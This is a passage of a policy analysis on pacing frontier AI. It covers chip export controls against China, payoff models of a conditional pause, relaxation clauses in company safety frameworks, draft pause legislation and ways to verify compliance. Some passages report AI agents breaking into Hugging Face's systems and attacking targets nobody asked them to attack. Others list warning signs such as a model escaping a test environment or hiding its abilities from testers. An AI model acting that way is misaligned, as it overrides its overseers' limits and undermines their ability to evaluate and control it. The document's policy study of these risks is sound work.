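Without export controls, A gets six months of extra time however it slows down, and a gentler slowdown only spreads those months over a longer period. A gentler slowdown gains more time in total when controls are in place, so a legislature that can rely on its export controls should prefer pacing to a moratorium.

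The last row describes A's testing rule if its firm takes six months to develop each model and cannot start the next until the three months of tests end. The firm makes six months of progress every nine months. With controls, its lead lasts six years instead of two releases. If training and testing can overlap, the rule shortens the lead by only three months, which the controls restore within a year.

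These results assume that the controls work immediately, but B keeps the chips it already has. If the controls took six months to slow B down, a halt in A would be over before the controls had any effect. If A slowed to half speed instead of halting, B would catch up after 18 months rather than 24. So A should introduce its export controls well before its domestic limits.

The calculation also assumes constant speeds. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. If that continues, the firm with better models and more chips could pull further ahead every month, and a six-month lead would be worth more than it is now.

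### If B evades the controls or builds its own chips

Suppose B's firm recovers half of its lost speed by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, so that it works at 87.5% of its normal speed. A can then halt for just under seven months before B catches up, or run at half speed for 16 months. Evasion on this scale shortens the halt by about one month and the slowdown by eight. Enforcing the export controls therefore matters most to a country that slows development rather than halting it.

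Making its own chips would take B longer. Suppose the controls hold B to 75% speed for a year, after which its new factories bring it back to full speed. With A at half speed, the lead falls from six months to three in the first year and disappears after 18 months, still six months later than it would without any controls.

A could end up worse off if the new factories made B faster than imported chips would have. Suppose A worked at full speed throughout, while B worked at 110% of that speed after the first year. A's lead would grow to nine months in the first year and then shrink by a tenth of a month every month. After 30 months of shrinking, it would be back to six months and still falling. Export controls are therefore more likely to help a country that expects the most dangerous period within a few years than one that expects it in 15 years.

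### The chips Beijing told companies not to buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. But by August, Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

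The same thing happened with the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump said after a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications individually. That month Chinese customs officials told border staff to keep the chips out, and other officials told technology executives to buy them only when "absolutely necessary", according to Reuters reports cited in All About Industries' *Nvidia As A Pawn in the Chip Dispute H200 in China*. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later testified that no sales were final and that China's policy was an obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had licenses in July but deliveries were still negligible.

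Some chips arrived after that. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4bn of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and did not explain why.

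Beijing evidently accepts a slower AI industry, at least for now, to become less dependent on American chips. Chinese companies would rather have the chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whom Anthropic quotes, called the impact of supplying them "huge, really huge." Some of the slowdown in China is therefore its own government's doing and might continue if Washington lifted its controls. Washington also can't count on getting Chinese restraint in exchange for more H200s.

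### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Companies can ship controlled chips to a third country, then either send them on to China or keep them in that country and rent them to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports it summarizes, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted export-control officials. The department then delayed for months before putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters need a license to supply. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23, 2026.

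The regulations that took effect four days earlier deal mainly with renting. Morrison Foerster explains several features that make their license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers harder to evade:

- A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore does not help.
- Data centers that pool their resources over a network count as one.
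- The requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips.

An exporter needs a license only if it knows about the Chinese customers, so a smuggler will try to hide them. A Chinese developer could also rent from ten unconnected data centers and stay below the threshold of about 760 H100s at each. That would be enough to answer customers' questions, but training a large model requires thousands of chips working closely together.

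The regulations also address the possibility that China will design its own chips and have them made abroad. They leave foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer isn't meant for a data center.

Early signs suggest that the rental rule is having an effect. Within about a week, data centers in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reported. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. That is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though some of the drop may have come before the rule.

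### How much the controls slow Chinese AI

No published estimate gives China's speed as a percentage, but we can make a rough estimate from Moonshot's forecast that the time between its releases could double. If each release brought as much progress as before, Moonshot would be working at half speed, which is slower than B in the example. At that speed, a rival six months behind would take 12 months to catch up if American developers halted. But this forecast comes from one company and assumes it loses all its overseas computing power, and developers that release models less often may improve each one more. Ahmed's projection that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind implies a smaller effect.

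Estimates of computing power are more common. An analysis cited by Anthropic found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, along with an end to H200 licenses, would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of six times. It also compared strict controls in 2030 with a policy of letting Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers. The table shows estimated American computing power as a multiple of China's.

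| American policy | China struggles to expand chipmaking | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. Skeptics would object that the choice of policy affects which column China ends up in. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If strict controls caused those efforts to succeed when they would otherwise have struggled, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would only have given it a larger lead in the years before that.

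Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* supports part of the skeptics' case, finding that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip subsidies years before the controls. It adds that Chinese factories still lack the machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Beijing's rejection of the H20 and H200 is evidence against a simple version of either view. China has kept pursuing self-reliance even when Washington offered to sell it chips, so loosening the controls probably wouldn't keep it dependent on American chips, as Huang hoped it would.

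More computing power does not translate directly into better models either. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having several times less computing power, partly because of distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026), which carries the same investigation, notes that this practice could undercut the chip controls.

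Distillation is less of a threat to the combined policy than to export controls alone. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would soon have less to copy, and a shortage of chips would hold them back more than it does now.

### Whether China would accept second place

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, want export controls to stay in place while the United States and China talk. The company expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeated that Washington should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", as part of a wider plan for pacing the frontier.

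In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress with trade restrictions if it refuses.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B's incentives depend on whether the export controls are permanent or a threat. If A restrains its developer, B gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. Suppose export controls lower B's payoff by 2. If they are permanent, B gets 1 by restraining its developer and 2 by racing, so it still does better by racing. If A imposes them only when B races, B gets 3 by restraining its developer and 2 by racing, so it does better by restraining its developer.

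| A's export controls | B restrains | B races | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | Race |
| In force whatever B does | 1 | 2 | Race |
| In force only if B races | 3 | 2 | Restrain |

Permanent export controls slow B down but give it no reason to restrain itself, because they stay in place whatever it does. To change B's choice, A has to be willing to lift them in return for restraint.

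A's offer matters as much as its threat. If a deal froze B in second place, restraint might be worth only 1.5 to B instead of 3, and the controls would have to reduce B's payoff from racing by more than 2.5 to make racing the worse choice. A could use a milder threat if it let B catch up to an agreed level of capability. But if A lifted its controls and B then broke the deal, A would have given up part of its lead for nothing. This risk is the best argument for Anthropic's position, and the argument's strength depends on how soon A would notice the breach.

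Washington's threat may also be weaker than it looks, because Beijing is already turning away the H200s that the United States would withhold. Losing rented computing power and chip-making equipment would probably matter more to China, since Chinese companies were still using American chips overseas until the November rule.

Others worry that threats would spoil cooperation. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." She cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. An explicit threat to throttle would seem to confirm that suspicion.

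So far the controls have not prevented the two governments from talking. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Rhodium Group notes that the United States issued its rule on rented computing power only days before Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. But agreeing to a channel for talks is a much smaller concession for China than slowing its developers would be, so the agreement is weak evidence that China would accept a pacing deal under pressure.

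### The order that shut off Anthropic's models

A government can also restrict access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable them temporarily for everyone, including users in the United States.

In the running example, A's firm sells $30bn a year at home and $20bn abroad. An order against foreign access would put the $20bn at risk. If the firm had to shut off its models for everyone for a month, it would lose a twelfth of its $50bn in annual sales, or about $4.2bn. It would also lose about $830m in profit, nearly as much as A's safety tests cost in a year.

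To avoid this, A's legislature should give developers time to set up a way to identify foreign users before such an order takes effect. It should also define "foreign" by something a company can check. The November regulations use the headquarters of a customer's parent company, which works for businesses but not for individual subscribers. For individuals, A could use the billing address, as tax authorities do.

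An order that named only B would not affect sales to allies, but it would be easier to evade, because developers in B could open accounts through a third country.

### Whether American bills contain both halves

The United States has the export controls but not the domestic limits, so no federal law requires developers to use their lead to work on safety. Amodei proposed such limits in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

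Some bills in Congress would set stricter domestic limits. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In November, the magazine Reason described the bill as outlawing superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pausing advanced AI development. The bill has no foreign counterpart to these domestic limits, such as the export ban in Sanders's data center bill. The main provisions of the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, are also domestic.

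The sponsors could rely on the existing chip controls to slow China, but the executive branch can change those regulations without Congress, and it reversed itself on the H20 within three months. BIS announced that even the November rule was the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the policy may depend on which officials have the president's attention. If Congress wants developers to slow down on the assumption that China will be slower too, it should write the chip controls into the same law. Failing that, it could have the domestic limits loosen if a president lifts the controls.

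Chip controls suit the SAFE AI Act better than the ban on superintelligence. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give the controls time to slow Chinese developers. A slowdown could then last for years. The ban has no end date. In the running example, B would catch up eight months after A stopped and could then build superintelligence. Unless the controls could stop B completely, A would need B to agree to stop as well.

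## Writing a pause that depends on others' restraint

On December 6, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Such a pause would not give China the lead, because it would begin only after China agreed to stop too. Country A could make country B the same offer, but much would depend on the wording.

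### Why the offer costs so little

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 3 if both restrain their developers and 1 if both race. A country that restrains alone gets 0, and its rival gets 4. Suppose each government can bind itself to restrain if and only if the other makes the same pledge. Then neither can restrain alone, so the payoffs of 0 and 4 are no longer possible.

| | B pledges | B refuses |
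|---|---|---|
| A pledges | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B pledges with probability p, pledging gives A an average of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while refusing gives it 1. Even if p is only 5%, pledging gives A 1.1 on average. If B refuses, A still gets the 1 it would have had anyway, so a very low chance that China would join is no reason to withhold the offer.

The pledge is safe for A only if it binds B. If B promised restraint and raced in secret, A could end up with 0. Suppose A thinks B will keep its promise with probability h, and that A would discover any cheating too late. A's expected payoff from the agreement is then 3h, which is better than racing only if h is above one-third.

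A would also lose protection if its legislature treated the offer as a substitute for rules it could pass alone. A market-access rule protects A's customers whether or not B restrains its developer, so A should not wait for B before passing one.

### Starting, lapsing and relaxing

If restraint starts only when others join, as in the table, A gives up nothing while it waits. But the offer puts little pressure on B, which can ignore it for years.

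A could instead start its restraint at once and let it lapse if B has not matched it by a deadline. Suppose A's firm works at half speed for three months while the governments negotiate. A's lead then falls from six months to four and a half. If the law lapses automatically, A can't lose more than that. With export controls holding B's firm to 75% of its normal speed, the lead would fall only to five and a quarter months.

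In return, B sees that A is serious. Suppose the early start lowers A's payoff by 0.2 whether or not B joins. An agreement raises A's payoff from 1 to 3, so the early start is worthwhile if it raises the chance that B joins by more than 10 percentage points.

AI companies use a relaxation clause, which lets a developer weaken its own safeguards if a rival operates without them. Like a lapsing law, it protects the careful side from having to be careful alone. But under a relaxation clause, the company usually decides for itself whether its rival has been careless enough to trigger the clause.

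### Relaxation clauses in company safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

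That wording may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer. It presented the protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations did something similar.

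Anthropic changed its position the most. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

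Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore makes its commitments on delay depend on what competitors do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

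| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
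| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a competitor that is close behind and careless. Neither commitment to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic is not safely in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it has not committed to doing so in these cases.

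Most people who call unilateral restraint futile have this situation in mind, and it is probably the current one. In November Amodei described American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). With gaps that small, clear evidence of a safe lead is hard to find. The commitment that depends on careful competitors also covers Chinese developers, few of which had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

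Escape clauses were part of the early thinking behind these frameworks. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls promoting "if-then" commitments, which require certain protections once a model has a certain capability. The participant expected these commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation with escape clauses, rather than through voluntary pauses.

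Legislators could improve such a clause by having officials decide when it applies. If B's firm released an equally capable model without testing it, A's firm could apply for relief, and officials would publish their decision and the reasons for it. They should grant relief only where the rival's model has made the safeguard nearly useless. If anyone can download a model from B that helps with hacking, blocking the same help in A's model protects fewer people. A safeguard against bad medical advice should stay, because it still protects patients who use A's model.

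### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). In September Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried about the recent speedup in AI progress and about the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers within six to 12 months.

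| Step in the plan | Who has to act | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Each company | Anthropic committed to this alone and has begun |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government help | No federal law |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and China | A dialogue and an incident hotline, but no limits |

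The promise about evaluators was the only unconditional one. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

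A promise among companies that each will slow down if the others do could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply. A's legislature can avoid the problem by putting the condition in a statute, so that each firm obeys a law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

The American government's response was mixed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI after their summit in Beijing in May, and in September the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The separate, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's on outside evaluators. Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*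 (2026). That is a good reason to reject a pause that binds only Americans, but a much weaker reason to reject one that starts on the same day as China's.

In his November 30 sequel, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He also called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Within a week he said he would support a verifiable global pause. Including China in the pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but not his other objection, that a pause would delay AI's benefits.

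### What the text has to settle

Drafters must first decide who has to join before anyone stops. In June, Anthropic said that several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group of democracies is too small for risks on this scale, and calls for a United Nations process that includes the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

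Those countries have a strong claim to help set the standards, but requiring every country's consent would be a mistake. If five governments each have an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 33%. With two governments, it is 64%. A should use the threshold suggested earlier for a treaty, which counts only countries with a developer within a year or so of the frontier. In the running example, only B qualifies.

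The text also has to define what it limits, because "AI development" covers everything from a student project to a frontier model. Anthropic's measures illustrate three possible limits. The company delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later ones.

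The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the amount of work lost depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would make research 20% faster, the company loses 2.8 days of work at the old speed by waiting 14 days, and 18 by waiting 90. If it would double the speed, a 14-day wait loses the full 14 days. The wait therefore slows research more as AI contributes more to its own development, which is when Amodei thinks a slowdown matters most.

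A limit on training is easier to define than a limit on research. A could propose a common ceiling on training at the level its own firm has already reached, to avoid keeping B in second place. A would gradually give up its lead in return for an agreement that B might sign.

A pause can also depend on evidence of danger, but Anthropic's experience shows how hard that evidence can be to judge. One of the company's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a fuller private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated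 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

In a November report on its newest model, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold. In a stock-market filing dated a day later, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model while the filing is about the company's direction. Zinner adds that Anthropic has admitted to noticing a past acceleration only after it had happened, and that some of its forecasts are not public.

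If a pause between two countries depended on that figure, they would argue about whether 1.97 is close enough to 2, using data owned by the company that would have to slow down. They would do better to agree in advance on several cruder warning signs, such as a model escaping a test environment, doing most of a research team's work for a month, or hiding its abilities from testers. The agreement should also specify what each country does when a sign appears, so that they do not have to negotiate during an emergency.

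Amodei was especially doubtful that governments could keep a pause in place for long. A fixed term makes a pause easier to start, because neither government commits itself forever, and they must check at each renewal whether the time is being used. But the agreement must also let A leave quickly if B cheats. Suppose A's firm pauses with a six-month lead while B's firm secretly keeps working at full speed. If A discovers this after two months but must give six months' notice before its firm can restart, the firm will restart two months behind. With one month's notice, it will restart three months ahead.

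A's law could then read roughly as follows:

1. The limit takes effect on the same day as an equivalent limit in every country that has a developer within a year of the frontier.
2. A's testing office decides within 60 days of another country's law whether it is equivalent, and publishes its reasons.
3. While the limit applies, no developer may train a model above the agreed ceiling or use a new frontier model for AI research in its first 90 days.
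4. If any two of the agreed warning signs appear, all training above half the ceiling stops for 60 days while both governments investigate.
5. The limit lasts 12 months, and both governments can renew it.
6. Either government can end it on 30 days' notice, either because of a serious breach or because a developer outside the agreement has come within three months of the frontier.

The ceiling should probably limit the number of computing operations used to train a model, despite the problems with that measure, because nobody can test a model before a developer has trained it. Officials would need to lower the ceiling regularly as training became more efficient.

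### How conditional pledges fail

If A's law applies only once B's developer has stopped, and B's law applies only once A's developer has stopped, both countries can obey their own laws and keep racing indefinitely. Each should therefore make its restraint depend on the other's binding commitment, not on the other having already stopped. The simplest way is for both limits to take effect on the same day, as in the draft.

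A government or company can also set conditions for a pause that are so demanding that it never has to act. Some of Amodei's conditions are necessary, since a pause without China would not solve the problem he describes and a pause that nobody could check would reward cheating. But terms like "global" and "verifiable" set no clear threshold, so somebody who wanted to avoid a pause could always find one more country that had not joined or one more data center that nobody had inspected. Anthropic's policy has the same problem, because it requires "strong evidence" about all competitors, and the company admits in it that it will often lack the information to judge.

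Naming the countries and setting a deadline for officials' decisions make this harder. Legislators can also test a condition before they adopt it by describing something the other side could plausibly do within two years to satisfy it. If nobody can think of anything, the pledge is only a statement of opinion.

Critics suspect that conditional pledges provide cover for racing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based this estimate on data it received between mid-August and late October, so it can't show whether the late-November measures slowed the company.

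Anthropic's financial interests are also a reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting evaluators. Karpf observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A company in the lead has reason to like a pause that freezes everyone's position, and officials in Beijing can see that as easily as an American critic can.

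The best test of a company's sincerity is what it gives up before its condition is met. A chief executive who welcomes somebody else's proposal has not given up anything yet. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which came a month after Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, is some evidence of sincerity. If country A's firm stopped entirely for six weeks, its lead over B's firm would shrink from six months to about four and a half. Anthropic gave up less than that, because it delayed only the next round of pretraining and continued its other work. It also benefited from the delay, because it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

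### Acting in parallel without a bargain

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thinks the United States and China should each make their own AI safer whatever the other does, because doing so is in their own interest. His paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) argues that a binding deal between them is probably impossible for now. He proposes that the two governments meanwhile tell each other about new threats and share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

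Sharing a test can reveal how to build the ability being tested, so Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety far more than capability. His example is a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to use. He also expects each country to learn from the other. China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation, and the United States could learn from that system without copying the censorship.

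This approach keeps each side from waiting for the other, but it works only for measures that benefit a country more than they cost it, whatever the other side does. Suppose a test costs A 0.1 and prevents harm at home worth 0.3. A should run it whether B restrains or races. The cost of a long halt to frontier training, however, depends on what B's firm does in the meantime. Sheehan accepts that parallel action might not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.

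The exchanges could still make a later pause more likely if the two countries are in an assurance game, where each needs confidence that the other will hold back. Sheehan expects American officials to learn from detailed conversations whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and to combine that with what they know of China's interests, rather than take the Chinese officials at their word.

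Knowing about a rival's safety practices is also less risky than knowing how capable its AI systems are. In the race models described earlier, countries can cut safety when they learn that they are close in capability. They have less reason to do so when they learn that a rival is testing carefully.

Sheehan opposes using the talks to trade Chinese promises on safety for looser American chip controls, because he thinks a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. He is probably right about research, where effort is hard to measure, but his argument is less convincing for a ceiling on training, which a government can enforce without enthusiasm. Ruling out the trade also leaves Washington with little to offer if China wants something in return for restraint, as Goldstein and Salib expect.

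### What China might accept

Asked about Amodei's comments on December 8, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global governance framework based on broad consensus. She also wanted countries to gauge "the appropriate level of regulation" and act promptly to keep AI under control. The News International does not quote her accepting or rejecting a pause. Requiring broad consensus could give many countries a reason to delay a deal that needs only two parties.

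Beijing's agreement to talks and a hotline is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on training. China's regulations are somewhat better evidence that it will restrain its companies when its own interests require it. According to Sheehan, the early rules aimed to control information, and regulators have since applied the same tools to companion chatbots and begun to develop safeguards for AI agents.

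Amodei is relying on that self-interest. He considers a global slowdown more realistic than a pause, AsiaOne reports. Democracies would adopt security measures and export controls that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. This would need no treaty. But a party that feared losing control to AI might equally decide to build the most powerful system itself and keep it in government hands, so A should not rely on B's fears in place of an agreement.

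A conditional offer would help show whether B intends to race whatever A offers. Campaigners such as PauseAI already ask governments for a pause by international treaty, but neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have proposed a specific text to the other. If A published a draft with a ceiling that left B's firm room to grow, B would have to accept it, propose changes or explain its refusal. Its objections would show whether it mainly minded the limit itself, the inspections or the remaining chip controls. Only an objection to the limit itself would mean that B intended to race regardless.

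## Checking that the other side complies

If B signed a pause like the one drafted above, A's officials would need to know whether B's firm had stopped its large training runs. That is harder to observe than anything the other designs depend on.

### What each design has to observe

| Design | What A has to observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rule or border charge | A product on sale in A | Lowest |
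| Safety conditions on chips, trade limits on non-parties | Another country's law and how well officials enforce it | Moderate |
| Export controls | Where chips are and who uses them | High |
| Conditional pause | Training inside foreign laboratories, and whether there are secret ones | Highest |

Market access rules need the least checking because a firm from B that wants to sell its model in A must show that the model passed the tests. A can turn away any model it couldn't examine. It doesn't need B's government to cooperate, and it doesn't need to know what else the firm has built.

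Officials already do this kind of testing. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's testing office examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, The Next Web reports. But outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper also says that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A's law should define what access is appropriate.

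The enforcement of a foreign law is harder to judge from outside than its text. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' self-reports do not replace external checks. A's officials would also have trouble working out whom to ask in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine bodies with a stake in AI and concludes that Beijing still has not clearly empowered anyone to evaluate frontier risks. *Local detours on a narrow path* adds that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to uphold even national law, but it points to a precedent in nuclear power, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work in China alongside two Chinese agencies, both within Party-led ministries. A could ask for similar joint inspections without insisting that B's regulators be independent.

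IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates three things that officials might check about a chip: its location, its user and its use. Export controls depend mostly on location and user. A pause depends on use, the hardest of the three to establish. A pause also requires A to be confident that the paused work is not happening anywhere in B. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses this problem at length.

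### Four ways of checking

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Large data centers, chip production and trade | What the chips are computing | None that the other side agrees to share |
| Location checks on chips | Chips outside their approved country or site | Chips without the mechanism, and what any chip is used for | Where companies keep their chips |
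| Embedded evaluators | Dangerous training and internal use at a cooperating company | Other companies and undeclared sites | Much of the company's work, to a few outsiders |
| Whole-lab inspection | Forbidden training and research at declared laboratories | Undeclared sites | Nearly everything, to a rival government |

### National intelligence on data centers and chips

Country A can start with intelligence, which it can gather without B's permission. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control, and when the two sides reached agreements in the early 1970s, they used satellites, aerial photographs and seismographs to monitor each other, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

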